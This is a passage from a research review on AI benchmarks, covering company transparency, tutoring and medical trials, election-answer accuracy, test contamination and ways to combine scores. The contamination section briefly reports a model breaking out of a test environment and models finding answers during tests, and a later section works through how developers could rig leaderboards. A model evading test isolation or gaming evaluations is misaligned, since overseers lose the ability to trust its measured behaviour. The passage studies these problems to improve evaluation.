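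Comparing companies supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Google and Meta tested more private versions on Chatbot Arena than most developers are known to have done, but they had the highest social impact scores of the large companies. They also have more money and staff than most rivals, which could support both activities. However, Meta's bias reporting became vaguer while the company was competing hard for rank, which, taken alone, is what the critics would predict.

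Stanford HAI argues that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The wide differences between companies partly support this, but companies in the same industry can face different incentives. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may demand more documentation, or these developers may compete less for public rankings, but the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

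Scores for environmental reporting fell sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had greatly increased commercial competition. This timing doesn't settle the question either, because leaderboards were becoming more prominent while companies also had more reason to hide how much computing power they used. A lack of measurement methods is an unlikely cause of the fall, since developers had already reported their environmental impact and Meta largely continued to do so.

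The interviews might have provided a more direct test, but the interview guide has no question about leaderboards. It lists time, legal risk, harm to reputation and resources as possible barriers, so interviewees who didn't mention rankings may still have considered them a barrier. The "business metrics" that the American designer mentioned could include benchmark scores, because more capable models attract more customers.

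The interviews are mostly about outside rewards in Haupt and colleagues' model, which are what a developer gains from customers, the law or its reputation. Those rewards appear fairly strong for avoiding offensive output and weak for studying labour conditions. Publishing a bias or energy result may even harm the developer. These pressures would remain if every leaderboard were removed, so they can cause neglect without benchmarks. Competition on scores may make the neglect worse, but showing this would require evidence that a team gave up social impact work to raise a score.

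Readers of published reports also cannot tell whether a company never tested for bias or tested and withheld the result. Of the proposed explanations, a race for higher scores would mainly discourage testing, whereas political pressure and fear of bad publicity would also discourage disclosure. Reuel and colleagues included a question about unreported internal tests in their interview guide, but their published results do not include a count of the answers.

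## Whether benchmark scores predict effects on people

Leaving societal effects out of rankings would matter less if capability scores predicted those effects. A school could then pick the top-ranked model and expect its pupils to learn more. To test whether scores predict effects, researchers have to measure the effects on people, and ideally compare several models in the same setting. A trial that compares one model with no model can show whether that model helped, but not whether a higher-scoring one would have helped more.

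### What 445 benchmarks set out to measure

A benchmark is unlikely to predict much beyond its own tasks if its designers never settled what it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often designers settle this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do. A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

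Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the 445 benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

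These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers what designers wrote rather than how well their tests work, and a benchmark with no stated definition might still predict how a model performs in an office. Bean and colleagues left out papers that dealt only with matters such as speed or energy use, so their figures don't cover tests of environmental impact.

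### Bias scores that follow reasoning ability

Another way to find out what a test measures is to check which other tests its scores correlate with. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that many safety scores rise with general capability. They call it "safetywashing" when developers present such gains as progress on safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, took this much further by running 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They compared the order in which each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

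$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, and a test of bias and a test of reasoning should agree less.

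Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but knowledge tests and reasoning tests correlated about as well with each other as among themselves. Correlations between bias benchmarks were often near or below zero, so two bias tests could give opposite results about which of two models is less biased. Bias may consist of several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

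They found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical BBQ item says that a woman and a man often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy, which is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Some of the bias reporting that Reuel and colleagues counted may therefore be about reasoning.

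More capable models tended to do better on one common measure of fairness but worse on another, DecodingTrust-Fair. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age and education, and the score measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Models that did well on knowledge tests tended to do worse here, perhaps because they had learned more about existing inequality and reproduced it.

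How a benchmark is scored also matters. Desai and colleagues analyzed tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, separating those graded by another language model from the rest. Sharing a grading method predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but sharing a subject did not.

Correlations of this kind can show that a test is mislabelled, but not that capability causes safer behaviour, because companies with stronger models may also spend more on safety training. Both sides of the comparison are also test scores, and neither comes from observing users.

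### Tutors in four settings

Education provides better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign students to an AI tutor and then test them. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread.

| Where | Who took part | How students met the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | In pairs, in lessons their teachers had planned | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
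| Tennessee | Pupils in 18 middle schools | Through a chat window beside practice problems | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| One large US university | 2,379 students | Through access built into their courses | −0.37 on final grades |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students | In tools that their own instructors designed | +0.26 on exams |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers gave half the mathematics classes Gemini for half their lessons over eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher set the goals, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which is reassuring because Google was testing its own product.

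The comparison classes carried on as usual, so the effect is that of the devices, pair work, lesson plan and model combined. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' part essential. The effect also varied widely between pupils. It grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting skill, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a pupil equally far below. Google and Fab AI want to reverse this pattern, and they warn that better accuracy or explanations alone won't be enough.

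In Tennessee, the tutor was Khanmigo, which Khan Academy had set up to give hints instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, assigned whole grades to use it with Khan Academy's exercises during daily remedial sessions over two school years. The gains were close to those that other studies had found for the same exercises without AI. Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo may explain this, since a more capable model would be unlikely to help pupils who didn't ask it anything. Message records show that although 96% of pupils tried it, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

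In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a different figure from the same trial, an estimated gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part actively for a full year. This is a fair measure of what regular practice achieves, but it still doesn't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises.

In a smaller experiment in the same district, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built the help into the routine that followed a mistake. Pupils got their next attempt right more often, but the evidence that they remembered more on a later test was weak.

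Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the negative result in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to a tutor also cut students' activity in the online course system by 0.90 standard deviations, possibly because students used the tutor in place of the existing coursework. The estimated losses were greater for first-generation students. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29, which is less certain. Course grades can also reward participation as well as knowledge, so students may have learned more than their grades suggest.

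Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes, such as exam practice, simulated clients or chatbots that answered questions with questions. Exam results rose by 0.26 at the class level, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Students took most of the exams on paper under supervision, so they could not have used AI to answer those. Course activity didn't change detectably.

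Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, but an instructor who spends weeks designing a tool may also prepare better lessons, and the trial can't separate these explanations. The two university trials also measured different outcomes, grades in one and exams in the other. An experiment within a single course is more informative. In Gallegos (2026), *Guidance Over Adoption*, encouraging Chilean econometrics students to use a course assistant did not improve their midterm results, but guidance on how to use it improved their final exam results.

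Nobody could have predicted from a model's rank whether these effects would be positive or negative. However, none of the four trials was designed to compare a stronger model with a weaker one, so they don't show how much capability matters when everything else is the same.

### Thirteen tutors compared

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly. The researchers recruited 2,383 adults, mostly students, to prepare for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. Each person took a test, spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person in the AI group to one of 13 tutors.

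AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and the AI tutors came within a point of human tutors on average. Gemma 4 31B, a lightweight open-weight model from Google, met the study's standard for equivalence with human tutors at a computing cost of 7 cents a session. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 a session, and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched its gains at a twentieth of the price.

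Expert tutors also judged the models' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts had clear preferences, with Anthropic's Opus models near the top. But some models that did poorly in these comparisons still taught as well as the human tutors. The ratings were better at predicting how often students disputed a model's answers, which happened less with models whose practice problems the experts preferred.

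One possible explanation is that all these models know GRE material well enough that additional ability adds little. Northcutt and colleagues suggest response speed as another explanation. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. They did not find this pattern in the verbal sessions, and other differences between students may partly explain it in the mathematics sessions.

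The study was also too small to rank the tutors precisely. Gains varied between students by about 16 points, and each tutor had roughly 160 sessions, so the difference between any two tutors has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, more than half the 6-point benefit of tutoring. A better model could therefore have taught noticeably more without the study detecting it. Handshake AI, which ran and funded the study, also had no group that practised GRE problems without a tutor, so some of the 6 points may come from practice.

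### Medical advice from older models

The clearest gap between a model's score and its users' results comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

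When researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion.

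All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are out of date. A current model may be much better at asking about a missing symptom, which would narrow the gap. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone in actual pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The method still applies to newer models. The difference between the two sets of results measures the effect of the interaction between the model and its user, which a test that sends the question straight to the model leaves out.

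### Voting questions before the midterms

Testing products that people already use avoids some of this artificiality. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

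Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

Anthropic's best models are at or near the top of the capability indices, so a voter who chose a chatbot by rank could have received poor information about voting. The comparison is loose because a company's chatbot may not run its best model. Voting rules also change and vary by state, so a correct answer may depend less on reasoning than on whether the product searches for current information.

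Even so, better systems probably have helped in this area too. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the models' answers inaccurate. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message. Velez, a researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories roughly three quarters of the time.

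The size of the improvement is uncertain because each test used its own questions and graders. A May 2026 study, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. That doesn't contradict the 14% in October, since the study used broader questions and tested different chatbots.

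Accuracy can also improve while another effect gets worse. Velez warned that chatbots probably favour candidates who are more prominent in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. This could make a contest less fair even if every answer about those candidates were correct. An error rate also doesn't show how many people missed a deadline or changed their vote. Finding that out would mean following voters, some of whom would have checked the answer elsewhere.

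### Why hard-to-measure effects drop out

The cost of following people helps to explain why so much remains unmeasured. A trial has a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times the trial's standard error (SE), the typical size of the error due to chance:

$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{SE}$$

The standard error in Sierra Leone was about 0.12, so a trial with 48 classrooms could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. To detect an effect of 0.07, about the size of the one in Tennessee, it would have needed around a thousand similar classrooms. Effects on mathematics are also easy to measure, because researchers can give everyone a test at the end. No comparable test exists for trust in the news or for how a recruiter treats applicants after reading a model's advice.

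In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that this skews policy. If governments act only on strong evidence, they will tend to act on effects that are easy to study, whether or not those effects matter most. Their example is bias. Developers can easily find openly hostile statements about a group and train a model to avoid them, but the model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

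In an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Bommasani and sixteen others make a serious case that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. An effect that nobody has measured may turn out to be small, and a rule against it could block benefits like those in Sierra Leone. Casper and colleagues don't deny the value of evidence, but they object to waiting for it before requiring companies to disclose what they know, since only the companies can provide some of it.

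A minister who gives little weight to poorly measured effects, as the benchmark designer does in Haupt and colleagues' model, isn't misreading the evidence. But even an important effect will then count for almost nothing until somebody pays to measure it better.

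## Ways to make scores harder to leak or game

Studies that follow people for months are expensive, so developers and buyers will probably keep relying on benchmark scores. Several proposals are meant to make those scores more trustworthy, either by keeping test items out of training data or by asking whoever publishes a score to disclose more about it.

No single remedy stops every kind of leak. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways a model can get help with a test. They call all five "contamination", using the word more broadly than usual to include answers that a model finds while taking the test.

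| What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | A public exam question turns up in web training data | Keep the items private |
| The material behind the item | A private medical question rests on a case report that anyone can read online | Control the sources, or write questions that combine several |
| The outcome | A forecasting question concerns an event that happened before training ended | Ask about matters still unresolved at that date |
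| The pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Change names and numbers, then compare scores |
| An answer found during the test | The solution is in the project's files or on the web | Isolate the model and read the record of what it did |

Keeping a test private stops its questions from leaking, and writing them from unpublished research also ensures that the model hasn't read the source material. Angulo and colleagues argue that privacy stops only leaks of the questions themselves, which is therefore slightly too strong. Isolating models during a test isn't fully reliable either, since models have broken out of a test environment in at least one case.

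### Private tests need a trusted keeper

The keeper of a private test holds the questions and runs the evaluation. This requires either the model's parameters, which leading companies rarely share, or access to the model through the company's servers. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that sending questions to those servers reveals the questions to the developer. The company could store them and train a later model on them, so a test may stop being private the first time someone uses it.

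Outsiders also have to trust the keeper's judgement, because they can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. Even carefully selected tasks can be badly flawed, as the errors in SWE-bench Verified show. Writing good questions is expensive too. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPQA's 448 questions at over $120,000, or about $270 each.

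Scores reveal information about a test's answers even when the test is perfectly hidden. Suppose someone submits thousands of random answer sheets to a yes-or-no test. Some will score a little over 50% by luck, and a majority vote among those sheets can score well above 50% on the same test, although it would do no better than chance on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simple defence for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin η:

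$$R_t = \begin{cases}[S_t]_\eta & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1}+\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *S* is the measured score, *R* is the published one, and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest multiple of η. With a margin of 1 point and a published score of 70, a measured score of 70.6 leaves the published score at 70, so small lucky gains give the competitor no information. A measured score of 71.8 raises the published score to 72.

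The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions *k* on an ordinary leaderboard, but only with the cube root of log *k* under this rule. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the worst-case error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard and by about 1.26 under the rule. On submissions from a real competition, the rule produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method, but the competitors had overfit little, so there was little to correct. The rule also hides small real improvements, and a competitor with several accounts can get around its simplest version.

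### Renewed questions and rewritten ones

Benchmark operators can instead regularly replace questions with new ones based on material published after the models' training ended. A question's age can affect scores. In an early case reported in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of a set of more recent ones.

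Renewing a test's questions costs money every time, and the new questions soon enter the next models' training data. Renewal also means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly. If a model scores 60% on January's questions and its successor scores 66% on July's, the successor may have scored higher only because July's questions were easier. Running the older model on July's questions would settle this, if the developer still offers that model. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could also link successive versions of a test.

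Rewriting old questions automatically is much cheaper, but Sun and colleagues found that it often doesn't work. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, trained them on the items of five benchmarks, and tried 20 ways of changing the items. They measured two things:

- **Fidelity:** the share of questions on which a model that had not seen the test got the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change.
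- **Resistance:** the share of changed questions on which a model's result stayed the same after it had trained on the original test.

The table gives average results for MMLU. Light exposure meant one pass through the test mixed with 20,000 other examples, and heavy exposure meant three passes through the test alone.

| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, light exposure | Resistance, heavy exposure |
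|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Shuffled answer options | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Six kinds of edit combined | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| New "analysis" questions on the same topics | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Sun and colleagues found that light edits to a benchmark barely helped, while heavy edits made it a different test. No method did better than the unchanged test by a statistically significant margin on all five benchmarks, but the four that wrote new questions did on both benchmarks where the team tried them. Heavy edits can also make the original answer wrong, as when one method changed "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States.

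Low fidelity isn't always a fault, because a harder new test may still be a good test. There was also an exception on RepliQA, whose questions concern invented people and events. Translating them into Chinese gave both fidelity and resistance of about 0.96, while resistance without any change was 0.71 or lower. The models had apparently memorized English text that helped them little in Chinese. Rewriting may therefore work better against memorized wording than against knowledge that a model can use in any form.

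Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to rewrite questions and reporting scores on both the original and rewritten versions, since a large gap suggests that a model relies on familiar patterns. Tune-before-test instead addresses familiarity by giving every model the same practice.

### Marker strings and unreadable questions

A marker string, or canary, is a long unique code that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can filter out any document containing it. If a model can write the code out, its training data probably included the files, although some web pages mention the code without containing any questions. Filtering misses questions that people have copied without the code. Markers are easy to add and are a sensible protection against accidents, but they depend on developers' cooperation, so they are almost useless against a developer who wants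 to cheat.

In a May 2026 paper, Al-Lawati and colleagues say they want to publish tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. They call such a test a contamination-resistant dataset and say it should have three properties. Nobody should be able to recover the questions with reasonable effort (irreversibility), a model should answer as it would answer the plain text (equivalence), and the test should work for many different models (interoperability).

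For each token in a question, most language models compute sets of numbers called keys and values and store them in a cache, so they don't have to reprocess the question as they generate an answer. Under the proposal, the benchmark's creators would publish this cache, one further set of internal numbers and the plain-text answers, but not the question itself. A model can use the published numbers to answer the question, but can't be trained on it in the ordinary way without its tokens. Because each model has its own internal format, evaluators would translate the cache from the format of a widely used "anchor" model to that of the model they want to test.

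Storage looks manageable, since a cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B and compression could cut this to 350 megabytes. Keeping the questions secret is harder. Researchers have recovered text from the caches of some models, though newer designs are more resistant. It also seems hard to make a cache both equivalent to the question and irreversible, because if a model treats the two alike, someone could add an instruction to repeat the question word for word. A developer could perhaps also keep the cache fixed and train the model to produce the published answers.

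Al-Lawati and colleagues have not tested the whole procedure. It is also unsuited to long conversations and to tasks where the model's actions change its later inputs, which are a growing part of evaluation. For now, it seems to protect more against careless web scraping than against cheating.

### What a published score should come with

Some remedies keep the test unchanged but have developers report more about the score. A decontamination report gives the overlap between a model's training data and each test, and explains how the developer measured it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the public could get this information for models from only nine of 30 leading developers. Four of the nine had open training data and five had published figures. Zhang and colleagues used a lenient standard, since they didn't assess the quality of the measurements.

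Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score. It records results for separate groups of items, the effort spent on getting the model's best performance, controls against each of the five kinds of leak, and whether others can generate new items. "Unknown" is a valid entry, so outside evaluators can complete the form honestly for a closed model.

Two coders applied these categories to the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 5% of the documents fully reported what the evaluators had done about leaked items, 21% mentioned it at all, and none covered all five kinds of leak. The coders gave the same code only 65% of the time, and a document may describe its later tests better than its first, but the gap in reporting is too large for these problems to explain.

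Another remedy is to report a second score that leaves out leaked items. To find them in programming tests, Anthropic has a Claude model compare each answer with the reference solution and rate how likely memorization is, according to a web summary of one of its system cards, also titled *Benchmark Contamination*. But an answer may match the reference because both use the obvious fix. If evaluators drop tasks because one model's answers look memorized, they will tend to drop tasks that it solved, and its second score will be too low. Dropping the same tasks for every model would make the comparison fairer, though the remaining tasks may still be unusually easy or hard.

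### An audit trail for SWE-Bench Pro

Ganhotra combines several of these remedies in one norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The table shows how this norm applies to SWE-Bench Pro, the programming test that OpenAI recommended in February 2026 before withdrawing its recommendation in July.

| Part of the trail | Public record for SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Results of manual review | OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, with five engineers reviewing each flagged task |
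| Items removed | OpenAI did not publish labels for individual tasks |
| Requirements that the tests assume but the task omits | Users cannot tell from OpenAI's audit which tasks have them |
| Leakage checks | OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorization in notes to their launch results |
| Score on a cleaner subset | Outsiders cannot calculate it from OpenAI's audit |

Because the broken tasks are not labeled, we can't tell how well the leading model did on the sound ones. Scores on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 80.3 passes per 100 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model's score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. It would be 72% if the model passed all 30 broken tasks and 50.3 of the 70 sound ones, and 100% if it passed only 10.3 broken tasks. A list of the broken tasks would give the exact figure.

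Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how it built or checked the test. The remedies conflict here, because keeping a test secret to prevent leaks also prevents a public audit. An independent auditor could inspect a private test and publish its error rate without revealing the questions, but everyone would then have to trust the auditor.

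### Whether practice has changed since BetterBench

Many of these recommendations are not new. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 good practices, including marker strings, clear documentation and a contact person. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 out of 15 for design but only 6.1 for implementation. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported statistical uncertainty, and 17 benchmarks had no easy way to replicate their published results. MMLU, one of the most widely used, had the lowest overall score.

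Some evaluators and developers have changed their practices. Artificial Analysis now relies largely on private items or answers, and OpenAI has publicly withdrawn its support for two flawed tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam. But the card also has a section on SWE-bench Verified, four months after OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting that benchmark. The audit by Angulo and colleagues suggests that disclosure is still generally poor. Its sample and questions differ from BetterBench's, so comparing them can't show how much has improved.

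### Combining tests so that cheating costs more

Leaderboard operators can also make cheating harder by changing how they combine test results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* compares a leaderboard to an election in which each test is a voter, and training on a test is like bribing that voter to rank one's own model first. A developer who cheats tries to top the overall ranking by training on as few tests as possible.

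Under a plain average, the developer should pick the tests with the most room for improvement. For *m* tests, the number it needs is the smallest *k* for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \geq m\,\Delta$$

where the *G*s are the possible gains in order of size and Δ is the gap to the leader's average. A model that trails by 6 points over ten tests needs 60 points in total. If it scores 60% on one test and 75% on another, training on those two could add 65.

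Mean win rate instead averages the share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each test. A 40-point gain on one test then helps a model only to the extent that it overtakes rivals on that test. The study calculated how many tests each model would need to train on to rank first, and found the following medians.

| Way of combining tests | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
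|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority: beat or tie each rival on at least half the tests | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate was clearly the hardest method for a typical model to game, but typical models rarely compete for first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the average. Pairwise majority may be at least as hard for strong contenders to game, though the margins of error overlap.

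The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method can find it quickly in every case. This gives little practical protection, because the researchers solved the real cases with standard software, and a cheat needs only an affordable set, not the cheapest. The researchers also assume that training on a test gives a perfect score on that test and doesn't affect scores on others. Real leaks usually raise scores less than that, and training on one mathematics test may improve scores on another.

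Under mean win rate, adding or removing other models can change which model comes first. Strategic nomination, which Fleisig and colleagues studied on Arena, exploits this weakness. Stanford's HELM leaderboard moved from mean win rate to average scores in 2025, partly because of the same weakness. Pairwise majority avoids the problem for any two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No such cycle affected first place in either benchmark.

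### Clean scores and social effects

All these remedies could succeed without improving our understanding of how a model affects people. For example, BBQ's accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with other bias tests, and keeping its items secret would not change that. BetterBench deliberately does not assess whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, because that requires experts in each subject.

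These remedies would still help with tests of social impact, which can leak too, but keeping these tests secret has an extra drawback. People disagree about what counts as bias, and those whom a biased model might harm have good reason to want to see the questions. Whoever holds the test could let their representatives inspect the questions in confidence, but someone would have to decide who represents them.

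## Ways to make societal effects count in evaluation

Even when a test is protected from leaks, people still have to decide what it should measure and how much each result should count. Impact-aware evaluation is designed to make societal effects count when people compare, release or reward models. The main designs differ in what they measure and who decides what matters.

| Design | What it measures | Who decides what matters |
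|---|---|---|
| Several measures side by side | Properties of a model, such as accuracy, bias and energy use | The organizers choose the measures, and each reader weighs them |
| One weighted score | The same kinds of properties, combined | Whoever sets the weights |
| Tests written with communities | Problems that particular people face or expect | The people who take part, and whoever invites them |
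| Evaluation in use | What happens when people use a product | Whoever runs the study |

### Several measures side by side

In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A reader could see whether a more accurate model was also slower or more toxic. Some later HELM leaderboards are narrower. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes HELM Lite, which covers ten sets of tasks in areas such as question answering and translation, and HELM Capabilities, which covers five harder ones. Stanford publishes safety results on a separate leaderboard, so a reader who checks only the capability rankings will miss them.

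Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* that fairness tests should not produce an overall ranking. One of their examples is software that describes images. Some blind people want descriptions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand a social scene, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. If one test rewards correct guesses and another rewards not guessing, averaging the two scores hides the choice between guessing and not guessing.

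Some of these conflicts are mathematical. Suppose a tool predicts who will commit another crime. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 people reoffend, it flags 500 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who would not have reoffended. In a group of 1,000 where 200 reoffend, it flags 200 people, 40 of them wrongly, which is 5% of those who would not have reoffended. The flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. No tool can equalize all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

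Wang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish separate results and let people who know the application choose. A scholarship committee might need a model that ignores race or one that takes it into account, depending on the law and the purpose of the scholarship. Wang and colleagues accept a ranking for a single, well-understood application if the evaluators state whose values they put first.

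This gives careful buyers more information, but it also lets others ignore inconvenient results. Wang and colleagues concede that existing suites often consist of whatever tests are easy to get. Several suites also measure the fairness of a model's writing by its answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what it writes freely.

### Energy ratings

Energy use seems easier to compare, since everyone can agree on a unit. The AI Energy Score project runs models on the same type of chip with 1,000 inputs for each of ten tasks, such as generating text or recognizing speech. It then gives each model one to five stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, so one very inefficient model can raise the others' ratings.

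This seems to have happened on AI Energy Score's leaderboard, where a buyer comparing the stars of two models in the smallest text class would pick the one that used more electricity. Phi-4 has one star for using 28.7 watt-hours (Wh) per 1,000 requests in a February 2025 test. Gemma-3-4b-pt has four stars for using 34.4 Wh in December, when another model in the class used 81.8 Wh.

The stars also leave out accuracy. Distilgpt2, a 2019 model too weak for most current work, has five. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a score that includes energy per successful task:

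$$\text{energy per success} = \frac{\text{energy per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

A model that uses 10 joules per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs 50 joules per success. One that uses 30 joules and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 33, so it is more efficient. The proposal also includes a minimum quality standard, so that a model that uses little energy but performs poorly can't get a high rating.

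A model's energy consumption depends heavily on how people use it. AI Energy Score lists Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 18 Wh per 1,000 requests in one table and 9,462 Wh in another, where the model could apparently reason at length before answering. Fortune (2025) reports that in the project's tests, models used about 30 times as much power on average with reasoning as without it. A developer could therefore earn a good rating by testing a model with reasoning off, then sell it with reasoning on.

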